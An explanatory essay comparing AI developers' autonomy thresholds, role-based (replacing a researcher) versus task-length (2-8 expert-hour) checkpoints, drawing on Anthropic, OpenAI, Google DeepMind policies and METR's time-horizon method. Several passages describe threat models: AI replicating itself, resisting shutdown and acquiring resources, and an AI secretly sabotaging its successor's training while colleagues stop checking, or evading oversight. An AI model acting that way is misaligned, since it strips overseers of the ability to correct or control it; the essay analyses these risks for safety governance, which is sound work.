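# Autonomy thresholds for AI: replacing a human role or completing a task of fixed length

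## What an autonomy threshold is and the two ways of stating one

An autonomy threshold is a set level of ability to work without human direction. The developer of an AI model chooses the level in advance and commits to respond if the model reaches it, usually by tightening security or examining the model more closely. Other capability thresholds concern biological weapons or hacking. Companies that train the most capable models include such thresholds in the safety policies they write for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, released its own that December. The policies were voluntary at first, but lawmakers have since drawn on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act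 among the laws that used such frameworks as a foundation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until the company rewrote it in February 2026, shows how a threshold works. It defined a capability threshold as a level of ability at which a model would pose meaningfully more risk under its existing safeguards and so need stronger ones. Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines training computation with gains in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in the methods for getting good work out of a model. If it was, the company ran a full assessment, in which it had to map the ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, test the relevant skills without interference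 from safety training, and forecast how far the scores might rise before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic described these tests as an early warning, meant to be triggered before a model reached the dangerous ability. The margin matters because safeguards take time to build. If a company learned only afterwards that a model had crossed the threshold, it would already have a model it could not adequately protect, and might already be selling it.

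OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly has two grades of threshold. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified those safeguards. These grades date from April 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

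Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds, but in it Anthropic separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it states it cannot commit to unilaterally. A current policy can therefore include a threshold without committing the developer to stop when a model crosses it.

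### The two risks behind the thresholds

One risk is that AI speeds up AI research until oversight cannot keep up. A model that does useful research helps to produce a better model, which does more of the research on its successor. Each new model may bring untested abilities and dangers, which people need time to find. OpenAI has said that a major acceleration could make new risks emerge too quickly for its existing oversight practices to identify and reduce them. This can happen without anyone misusing the model if checks take months and the next model takes weeks.

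As of late 2026 the companies describe this process as partly under way. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports his remarks, along with a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, AI can speed up its own development considerably well before the process is fully automated, and developers have to decide at what point along the way to set the threshold.

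The other risk is an AI system that keeps itself running and makes copies of itself outside human control. OpenAI calls this autonomous replication and adaptation, and defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to maintain and expand its operations, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. Anthropic described systems that earn revenue and spend it on running copies of themselves, in large operations that are hard to shut down. Such a system would need to obtain money and computers, install working copies of itself, and keep repairing what broke, without human help.

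The policies give more weight to self-improvement than to replication. OpenAI once listed both under "Model Autonomy". In April 2025 it moved self-improvement into the group of dangers it tracks most closely and put replication in a group for further research, saying that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature. Anthropic had already stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger for higher safeguards in October 2024, after concluding that the abilities it first had in mind would not warrant them. As a result, most of the argument about autonomy thresholds is about AI research. But both risks depend on long stretches of unsupervised technical work, so Anthropic could use one early checkpoint for both.

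### A worker and a piece of work

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 states autonomy thresholds in both ways. The AI R&D-4 threshold requires an AI to be able to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The Model Autonomy checkpoint requires it to be able to complete a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take a human expert "2-8 hours".

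A role threshold refers to a kind of employee, such as a researcher, while a duration threshold refers to the time a human expert needs for a task, such as a software task. A restaurant owner trying out a new cook could ask either kind of question. To decide whether she could replace the junior cook, the owner has to know what a junior cook does over a month, including the parts nobody wrote down, such as noticing that the fish has gone bad or knowing when to fetch the head chef. To find out whether she can make dishes that take a trained cook three hours, the owner needs some recipes, a clock and somebody to taste the results.

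A newcomer might make every three-hour dish well and still be unable to do a junior cook's job. Someone who can do the job is much less likely to fail at those dishes, provided that the job includes them. Anthropic relied on this asymmetry. If a model fell short of the 2-8 hour checkpoint, Anthropic took that as enough to show that it was also below the research thresholds. Reaching the checkpoint did not show that a model could do the researcher's job, but it committed Anthropic to begin testing for the job itself, to publish an update, and to aim to have met or nearly met a higher security standard called ASL-3, which is designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model.

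AI R&D-4 had heavier consequences. It required Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 security standard and to write a case identifying the dangers from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. In this policy, then, the duration threshold was a low-effort early check on the role threshold. It is harder to say whether a duration threshold could replace the role threshold entirely. Some policies now also use an acceleration threshold, which is a given increase in the pace of AI progress. By July 2026, Anthropic's own threshold referred to its entire research staff or a doubled rate of progress instead of one junior researcher.

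### Ruling out, and the test that stands in

Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is below it, and establishing a crossing means showing that the model has reached it. A developer may be unable to do either, and the safety policies call for precautions in such cases. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make the case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. The company warned of a possibly substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

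OpenAI went through such a period in the summer of 2026, over hacking rather than autonomy. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It immediately tightened security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. A stricter standard of proof, which required that finding before acting, would have delayed the precautions by 25 days.

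In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 autonomy threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, rather than relying on that judgement alone.

Nobody measures a capability threshold directly, because it describes what a model could do in the world, while a test gives a score on a set of problems. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A model that passes the indicative score has not necessarily crossed the capability threshold. An internal committee weighs the scores together with other evidence and can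 ask for slower work, such as probing by human experts or a study by an outside group. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because better tools and prompts may get more out of the same model later.

The 2-8 hour checkpoint uses tasks of that length as a proxy for the researcher's job, and a particular set of coding problems as a proxy for the "wide range" of such tasks. The set of problems can change while the threshold stays the same. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its earlier policy with an evaluation it considered a stronger measure of the same 2-8 hour ability. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Such omissions make a model look weaker than it is, so an evaluation could wrongly rule out a capability the model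 has, although Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

### Expert-hours, human baselines and saturation

Duration thresholds are stated in expert-hours, the working time a skilled human needs for a task, however long the AI takes. If a professional translator needs three hours for a contract and a program produces an equally good version in a minute, the contract is still a three-hour task. The choice of human matters a great deal because someone with two years of school French might need a week, so Anthropic's checkpoint specifies a domain expert.

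The length of a test task comes from a human baseline, which is a timed attempt at the task by a skilled person. A guessed length is less reliable, but even a real timing may reflect one unusually quick expert who already knew the working environment. A length in expert-hours can therefore look more exact than the evidence behind it.

Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a test that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Nearly all adults would get full marks on a spelling test for seven-year-olds, whether they are novelists or can barely write a business letter. A developer can rule out an ability when a model fails a test of it, but not once models stop failing. Full marks don't establish that a model can do the job either, because the test may have covered only a small part of it. The developer is left uncertain whether the model has reached the threshold.

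Some proposals would change the units in which thresholds are stated. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold faster pace of progress. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that OpenAI never gave a working definition of the "generational improvement" whose pace it proposes to measure. The essay instead proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, passes two months on METR's measure. In December 2026, OpenAI itself suggested basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, rather than whether it can do a job or how long a task it can complete.

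A two-month task sounds closer to a researcher's job than an eight-hour one, but we can't tell how close from length alone. How long must the tasks be, and how reliably must a model complete them, before we can conclude that it could do the job? Which parts of a job does a fixed-length task leave out, and what does it make definite that a job title leaves vague? Which of the two thresholds can evaluators measure on the models of 2025 and 2026, now that many older tests have become too easy?

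## Thresholds that name a job

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all put role thresholds for AI research into their safety policies. The workers used as the benchmark range from one junior researcher to a company's entire research staff. The policies also differ on whether the AI must be able to replace those workers or only help them.

### The wordings and the safeguards they trigger

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, in its policy of 31 March 2025. A model would reach AI R&D-4 once it could "fully automate" the job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. AI R&D-5 is an acceleration threshold.

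AI R&D-4 required both the ASL-3 security standard and a written case about a model pursuing its own goals, and the written case was probably more important. When Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, it explained that the harm it had in mind at AI R&D-4 was mainly sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which would not usually require anyone to steal a model. Security against theft does little to prevent that kind of sabotage.

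OpenAI published its role thresholds on 15 April 2025. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI lists only security controls as safeguards for this level. Its High level for hacking also requires protection against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour by the model when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. OpenAI treats the High level for self-improvement mostly as a time to prepare. Reaching it suggests that self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and by then OpenAI wants to have made good progress on the safety work that the Critical level will demand.

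The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two alternative signs of it. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator because it should appear first. The other is a fivefold faster pace of progress. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet specified the safeguards that would allow development to continue past this level.

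Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". It reaches the acceleration level if it has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially.

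Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for the automation level and level 3 for the acceleration level, on a scale based on one from RAND, an American research organisation. Security level 4 can include isolating the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model, and strengthening the data centres that hold them. A model at either the automation or the acceleration level also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases it or uses it internally for high-risk work. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments because a model with advanced research abilities can pose a risk there too.

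AI R&D-4 is the only one of these thresholds that its developer has clearly dropped. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer includes an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now considers its research threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. For this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats, and have outsiders review its published risk reports. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's level 4, as Google DeepMind does for an AI that can replace a team.

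OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it used the existing framework to rate Astra. The 2025 wording of the High level therefore appears to remain in place in December 2026, but it may not last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, does not mention a job.

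Google DeepMind listed no change to its two research levels in the notes on its April version. Its web page for the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, still showed that version in July.

| Threshold | Workers named | What the AI must do | Cost limit | Comparison year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025, since dropped) | One entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replace fully | None | None |
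| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | A mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Give equivalent help | None | 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator (April 2025) | A research scientist | Surpass humans | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (April 2026) | Any team at Google improving AI | Replace fully | About the same as the team | None |
| Anthropic, research staff (July 2026) | All its research scientists and engineers | Replace fully | Up to five times the staff's | None |

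### What each part of the wording does

Seniority is harder to compare than it looks because the titles do not belong to a single career ladder. A research engineer roughly builds the software and runs the experiments, while a researcher has more say in which experiments to run and what the results mean. A model could write code as well as a mid-career engineer and still choose worse experiments than a new graduate, in which case it would match the more senior worker before the junior one. OpenAI's threshold uses an even vaguer term, "superhuman", without specifying whether the agent must be better than a typical research scientist or better than the best one alive.

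The phrase "remote-only" in AI R&D-4 excludes physical work, such as replacing a faulty cable in a server room. A remote researcher does everything through a computer, and an AI can use the same channels. The job still involves much more than coding, including attending video calls, arguing over plans and asking colleagues for help.

The word "fully" sets the strictest condition in the replacement thresholds. A model that lacks even one ability the job needs stays below the threshold, however good it is at everything else.

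Replacing a team instead of one worker adds the work of dividing up a project, checking one another's results and deciding when to give up. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI must be able to replace every team, including the one with the most open-ended research, or that replacing a single team is enough, even one with unusually routine work. The first reading fits better with the very strong security that the company recommends.

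Some thresholds count an AI only if it can do the job at a practical cost. Suppose a researcher costs a company $500,000 a year. Anthropic's current limit would allow an AI that costs up to $2.5 million to do the same work, whereas Google DeepMind's would require something close to $500,000. AI R&D-4 had no limit, so an AI that needed $50 million of computing to do one junior researcher's job would in principle have counted. A limit excludes such impractical systems, but it also makes the threshold depend on computing prices, so an unchanged model could cross it when prices fall.

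Comparing models with a fixed year catches gains that build up over several releases. If three successive models each raise researchers' output by 25%, together they nearly double it, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. OpenAI would see the whole gain if it compared the third model with 2024, but only a 25% gain if it compared that model with the second.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to their own employees in their thresholds. This gives their assessors real people to compare the AI with, but it makes the thresholds hard for companies to share, because an entry-level researcher at a leading laboratory may have skills that another company would expect of its senior staff. A regulator who wanted one rule for the industry would have to describe the job without naming an employer.

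### Replacement and added help

AI R&D-4 was about replacing a human worker. OpenAI's High level is about helping one, since it imagines an engineer who assists a researcher, and the researcher stays. A model could meet either threshold without meeting the other, although the two were introduced close together and seem similar in meaning.

A model might write, test and repair research code extremely well but be unable to judge which results matter. Researchers who use it would get far more done, perhaps as much as if a good engineer had joined each of them. That would meet OpenAI's High level. But the model could not do a junior researcher's whole job, so it would stay below AI R&D-4.

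Suppose a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does, at an entry-level standard, but is so expensive that the company can run only ten copies. It would meet AI R&D-4, which had no cost limit. It would fail the High level on two counts, since most researchers would get no assistant and the few who did would get the equivalent of a beginner instead of a strong mid-career engineer.

The difference affects what the companies have to do. The superb coding model would have triggered only security controls at OpenAI, and nothing under Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. For the expensive beginner, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing why the model would not sabotage its work.

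The thresholds also differ in when a company can apply them. Anthropic could in principle judge what a model can do before giving it to the research staff. Impact depends partly on the staff, who may take months to learn to use a new tool or may never learn. A cautious company that kept a very able model away from most of its researchers would see little impact from it. OpenAI can try to estimate impact in advance, but it can only observe it once people are using the model, when the safeguards should already be in place.

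The same difficulty is greater for Google DeepMind's acceleration level, because it applies to a model that people have already used to speed up progress. The company therefore sets "alert thresholds" somewhat earlier, so that it can respond before a model reaches the level.

### The case for naming a job

A job includes work that nobody would think to put in a test. For example, a junior researcher might notice that a result looks too good, discover that some test questions had leaked into the training data, and warn the team before they spend a month building on the mistake. A list of research tasks could easily omit this work, but a model that can't do it hasn't fully automated the job, however well it scores on the listed tasks.

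Naming a research job also keeps the threshold close to what the companies fear, which is AI doing AI research faster than people can oversee it. Anthropic gives automated AI research particular attention because it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. A score on a set of coding problems is evidence of that danger only if skill at those problems carries over to software work in general, and from there to research. A role threshold moves most of these assumptions from the definition to the assessment, where people can argue about them.

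A role threshold is practical for boards because directors can approve it once and let staff replace the tests used to check it. At Anthropic, the board of directors approves changes to the policy. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A director or legislator with no technical training can also follow an argument about whether an AI could do a junior researcher's work, but probably won't know whether a score of 60% on a coding benchmark is alarming.

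A threshold that names a job can seem clear even when people understand it differently. One director may picture a graduate who needs weekly supervision, and another a recent PhD who already publishes good papers. Both can vote for the same threshold and later disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

Developers also have an advantage with research jobs that they lack with weapons, because they employ the researchers and can watch how their work changes. Google DeepMind says it may use its own progress in speeding up AI research as evidence, alongside formal tests. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research, so it should not be missing abilities that others would find. This argument is reasonable for a large laboratory, though it depends on the laboratory's staff using the model well.

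### Danger before replacement

Employers can combine many tasks into one job because human abilities tend to come together. Somebody who writes excellent research code can almost always summarise a meeting or keep track of a deadline. AI models can be excellent at one part of a job and very poor at another. A threshold for full replacement therefore depends on the part a model does worst, even though the danger may depend on the part it does best.

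A model does not have to outperform humans at every task to matter. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that it is becoming harder to determine how capable a model is, because it may outperform humans in some areas and be difficult to evaluate in others (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

AI could greatly speed up research without crossing a replacement threshold. Suppose a junior researcher works 40 hours a week and an AI can do all but 2 hours of that work. The AI has not fully automated the job, but one person could spend 2 hours a week on each of twenty such jobs, so the company would get the output of twenty junior researchers from one. Real work is harder to divide, because that person would have to understand twenty projects well enough to make the right call on each. But even if the true figure were five,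 junior research work would speed up a lot without the AI reaching the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Sabotage may require even fewer of the job's skills. An AI could tamper with its successor's training without being good at choosing experiments. It would need access to the training systems, some skill at hiding what it did, and colleagues who had stopped checking its work closely.

The companies have partly answered this objection by adding thresholds that a model can reach without being able to do anybody's job. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting independently and deceptively. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower level for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

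Astra shows why the separate thresholds are useful. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. That month it also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. A policy with only a role threshold for researchers would have done little to address Astra's hacking ability.

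Separate thresholds work well for hacking and sabotage, which are different dangers from automated research. They do not solve the problem of the twenty junior jobs, because the danger there is the partly automated research itself. A threshold for added help, such as OpenAI's High level, or one for the pace of progress can cover that danger.

### Speed, cost and copies

A company that trains a model to do a junior researcher's job can run as many copies as its computers allow. If it ran 1,000 copies around the clock, each would work 168 hours a week instead of 40, and together they would supply the hours of 4,200 full-time junior researchers. If each copy also worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do the work of 42,000. A threshold defined by one worker's job doesn't distinguish these copies from a single slow one.

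Progress does not grow in proportion to the number of workers. AI experiments need computing power, and 42,000 junior researchers sharing the chips meant for a few hundred would spend most of their time waiting. Many would also try the same ideas. But even a small part of that labour could still be very valuable to a company, and the job title would not help a board estimate how valuable.

OpenAI says that its AI agents do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In hours alone, that is more than one full-time assistant for each researcher. But the High level also depends on how good the assistant is, and three days of routine work may be worth less than an afternoon from an experienced engineer. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it does show that a company can rely on AI for a large volume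 of research work while its researchers remain in their jobs.

The wording of a role threshold can address part of this problem. OpenAI's High level is based on the total impact on researchers, so it should include gains from fast or numerous copies as well as from clever ones. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cost limits have a rougher effect, since a company can run many copies of a model that does the work affordably. Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, not from a model alone. If that is right, assessors who compare one copy of a model with one employee could substantially underestimate what the whole laboratory can do.

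### When the job itself changes

Staff who can delegate work to AI soon stop doing it themselves. A junior researcher in 2024 might spend four days a week writing code and one day making small decisions, such as which of two settings to try next. By 2026 she may have the same title but hand nearly all the coding to agents. She would then spend her week directing a dozen of them, working out which results to trust and choosing what to investigate next.

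A model that could do all of a researcher's 2024 job, including the small decisions, might be unable to do her 2026 job. If assessors compare it with the people currently in the role, they will conclude that it is below the threshold. The next model may take over some of the checking, but the people in the role will then take on harder work, and assessors will compare the model with that. AI R&D-4 had this problem because it named no year. A model could have done everything Anthropic expected of an entry-level researcher when it wrote the policy in 2025 and still have looked inadequate beside a researcher hired later.

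The job could also disappear. If a company decides that agents do beginners' work well enough, it may stop hiring beginners. Assessors would then have nobody to compare the AI with when the comparison matters most.

A company can fix the baseline year, as OpenAI did when it chose 2024, and then count everything that AI has added since, however much the work has changed. But as time passes, fewer people can say reliably what a researcher achieved without modern AI. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compared attackers using a model with attackers who had only the online resources of 2023. It admitted in a footnote that this comparison was hard to make in practice. A company could make such comparisons easier by keeping records from the baseline year, such as samples of real assignments, the time staff spent on them and the work they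 produced, but it has to collect these before everyone starts using the new tools.

Anthropic's current threshold avoids the problem in a different way. The threshold is an AI that could take over all the research work that humans still do, so it applies equally in 2024 and 2028, however the company divides research among juniors, seniors and AI agents. The disadvantage is that AI would reach this threshold very late.

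### Too high for a first trigger

It was already reasonable to complain that AI R&D-4, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research, required the right document too late. Anthropic had to make a written case about sabotage only once a model could do a researcher's entire job. But a model could be in a position to commit sabotage well before that, once staff let it write important code and no longer read every line.

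Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 supports the complaint, since the company wrote it for a model it had placed below AI R&D-4. The security requirement also mattered much less by 2026, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place to address the risk from biological and chemical weapons. Crossing the threshold would therefore have changed less than the 2025 policy suggested.

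A lower trigger also has a drawback, as Anthropic's withdrawn trigger for autonomous replication suggests. If a company often has to take expensive precautions against models that prove harmless, it will be tempted to raise the threshold or abandon it. It also helps if a threshold is hard to cross by accident, because when a model can replace a researcher, few people will dismiss the finding as a quirk of the test.

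These arguments favour having more than one threshold, and the companies have moved in that direction. OpenAI deliberately set its High level early to leave time for safety work before the Critical level. Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind introduced its lower levels in 2026 to identify less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic raised its research threshold from the work of one junior researcher to that of the entire staff, but also wrote that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. The 2-8 hour checkpoint of 2025 was one such threshold.

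## Thresholds that name a task length

Anthropic's 2-8 hour checkpoint began in 2023 as a full trigger for stronger safeguards, with a pass mark. A year later, the company dropped the pass mark but kept the task length. METR has since developed a way to express almost any model's capability in hours, and others have proposed thresholds on that scale.

### The 2-8 hour checkpoint and its history

In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test whether a model could do simpler versions of the work it would need to replicate itself outside human control. Each task would take a domain expert, though not a world-class one, roughly 2 to 8 hours. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. A model that passed at least half the tasks met the threshold and needed the safeguards Anthropic called ASL-3. Anthropic committed to pause training if those safeguards were not ready,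 while it worked out how dangerous the model was.

Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders. One was to add an administration page to a web software library. Another was to retrain an open language model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday but otherwise behaved normally. The other three involved hacking, such as writing a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing for each attempt, which it considered roughly equal to 8 hours of an expert's time.

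Anthropic set the pass mark low because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. A model could have met the 2023 threshold while succeeding in only 7% of its attempts at 2-8 hour tasks, assuming that it had the same chance at every task and that its attempts were independent. It would have had about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so it would have passed about half the tasks.

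In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into the Model Autonomy checkpoint. It explained that it had picked these abilities to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed they called for ASL-3. The checkpoint kept the task length of 2-8 hours but dropped the ten tries and the requirement to pass half the tasks, and the new policy gave no way to tell what score would count as reaching it. If a model did reach the checkpoint, the company would specify the safeguards for the research threshold in more detail and look for other risks to add to its list.

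### Objections to the change

Some critics objected that Anthropic had raised the threshold. One comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the new policy, describes the new research threshold as "much higher" than the old one for autonomy. Under the 2023 policy, a model that occasionally completed 2-8 hour tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the 2024 policy, autonomy alone did not require them until a model could replace a junior researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress, although Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting the security standard by the checkpoint. Other critics asked why the company had replaced a threshold based on an already worrying ability with one based on an ability that could be catastrophic.

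Later evidence supports Anthropic on this point. In November 2025, METR judged that even a model able to complete 20-hour tasks half the time would probably be too weak to automate AI research or survive on its own. If METR is right, the 2023 trigger would have required expensive security for models that posed little danger of doing either.

Critics also objected that the trigger no longer depended on a test result. The 2023 trigger already had a loophole, since Anthropic could decide that a test had been too conservative and write a new one. But outsiders could at least compare a published score with a published pass mark. METR's judgement about 20 hours does not answer this objection, because Anthropic could have kept a pass mark and raised the task length to, say, 40 hours. Anthropic separately said that it abandoned fixed tests because they can miss new risks or turn out to be too strict.

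The old pass mark was also less clear than it looked. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* originally accused Anthropic of misreading its own rule when it tested Claude 3 Opus. The post treated passing half of the five listed tasks as the threshold, whereas Anthropic had called that score a "yellow line". An Anthropic employee replied that the company used this term for a score above which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Another participant reread the policy and concluded that the threshold was success on half of all tasks of that kind, and that the five were only a sample. The post's author accepted this and withdrew the accusation.

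The same participant pointed out that five tasks are too few for a good early warning. If a model could pass 60% of all such tasks, it would pass two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time, and Anthropic would wrongly think the model had not crossed the threshold. A reliable duration threshold needs many more tasks and a rule for combining the results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) sets out METR's five-step method.

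METR first chooses the tasks. The original set had 170, nearly all of them in software or machine learning. Of these, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less. One example is picking out which of four files is a certain type of program. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are research engineering problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

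METR then times skilled people on the tasks. It used more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people take 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5, so a single very slow attempt has less influence. METR estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no baseline.

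Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so skilled people did not do much better than a model with a 50% success rate. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because many of the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded.

Next, Kwa and colleagues run the model about eight times on each task, with software that lets it use a computer, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a range of scores, they set the pass mark at a human level. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. They give similar tasks less weight, so nine variations on one problem together count as much as three separate tasks.

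The fourth step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each model a 50% time horizon, h, and a value β that describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses logarithms so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

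Finally, METR reads the time horizons off the curve. When a task is exactly h long, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success. For the 80% horizon, METR finds the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. With natural logarithms, this is h × e^(−1.39/β).

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These two points imply a β of about 0.82. With that value, the formula gives the model a 56% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Whether it had reached a 2-8 hour checkpoint depends on how the checkpoint defines success. If the model had ten tries at each task and needed only one success, as in Anthropic's 2023 rule, it would probably have passed well over half of METR's tasks of that length. It would have fallen far short of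 a rule that required 80% success. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint did not include a success rate, so the curve alone can't show whether the model reached it.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method with 228 tasks. These include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human baselines for only 5 of these long tasks and estimated how long the others take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, lists this version as current.

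The change of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. If a policy had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it because METR updated its test. A threshold in hours therefore has to specify the version of the test as well as the success rate.

### Whose time counts

A person who already knows a piece of software can fix it much faster than an equally skilled outsider. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintain the code. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

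METR's baselines come from people who know the field but have no background in the particular task. This makes the comparison fair, since a model usually lacks that background too, but it also makes the hours easy to misread. At METR's ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. A manager who hears that a model can do a full day's work may expect it to save her own team a day, when it would save them an hour or so.

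Anthropic's phrase "domain expert" could refer to an expert in web programming who has never seen the code in question or to one who wrote it. The choice of expert could matter more than the choice between 2 hours and 8, because the longest tasks in the 2-8 hour range are only four times as long as the shortest.

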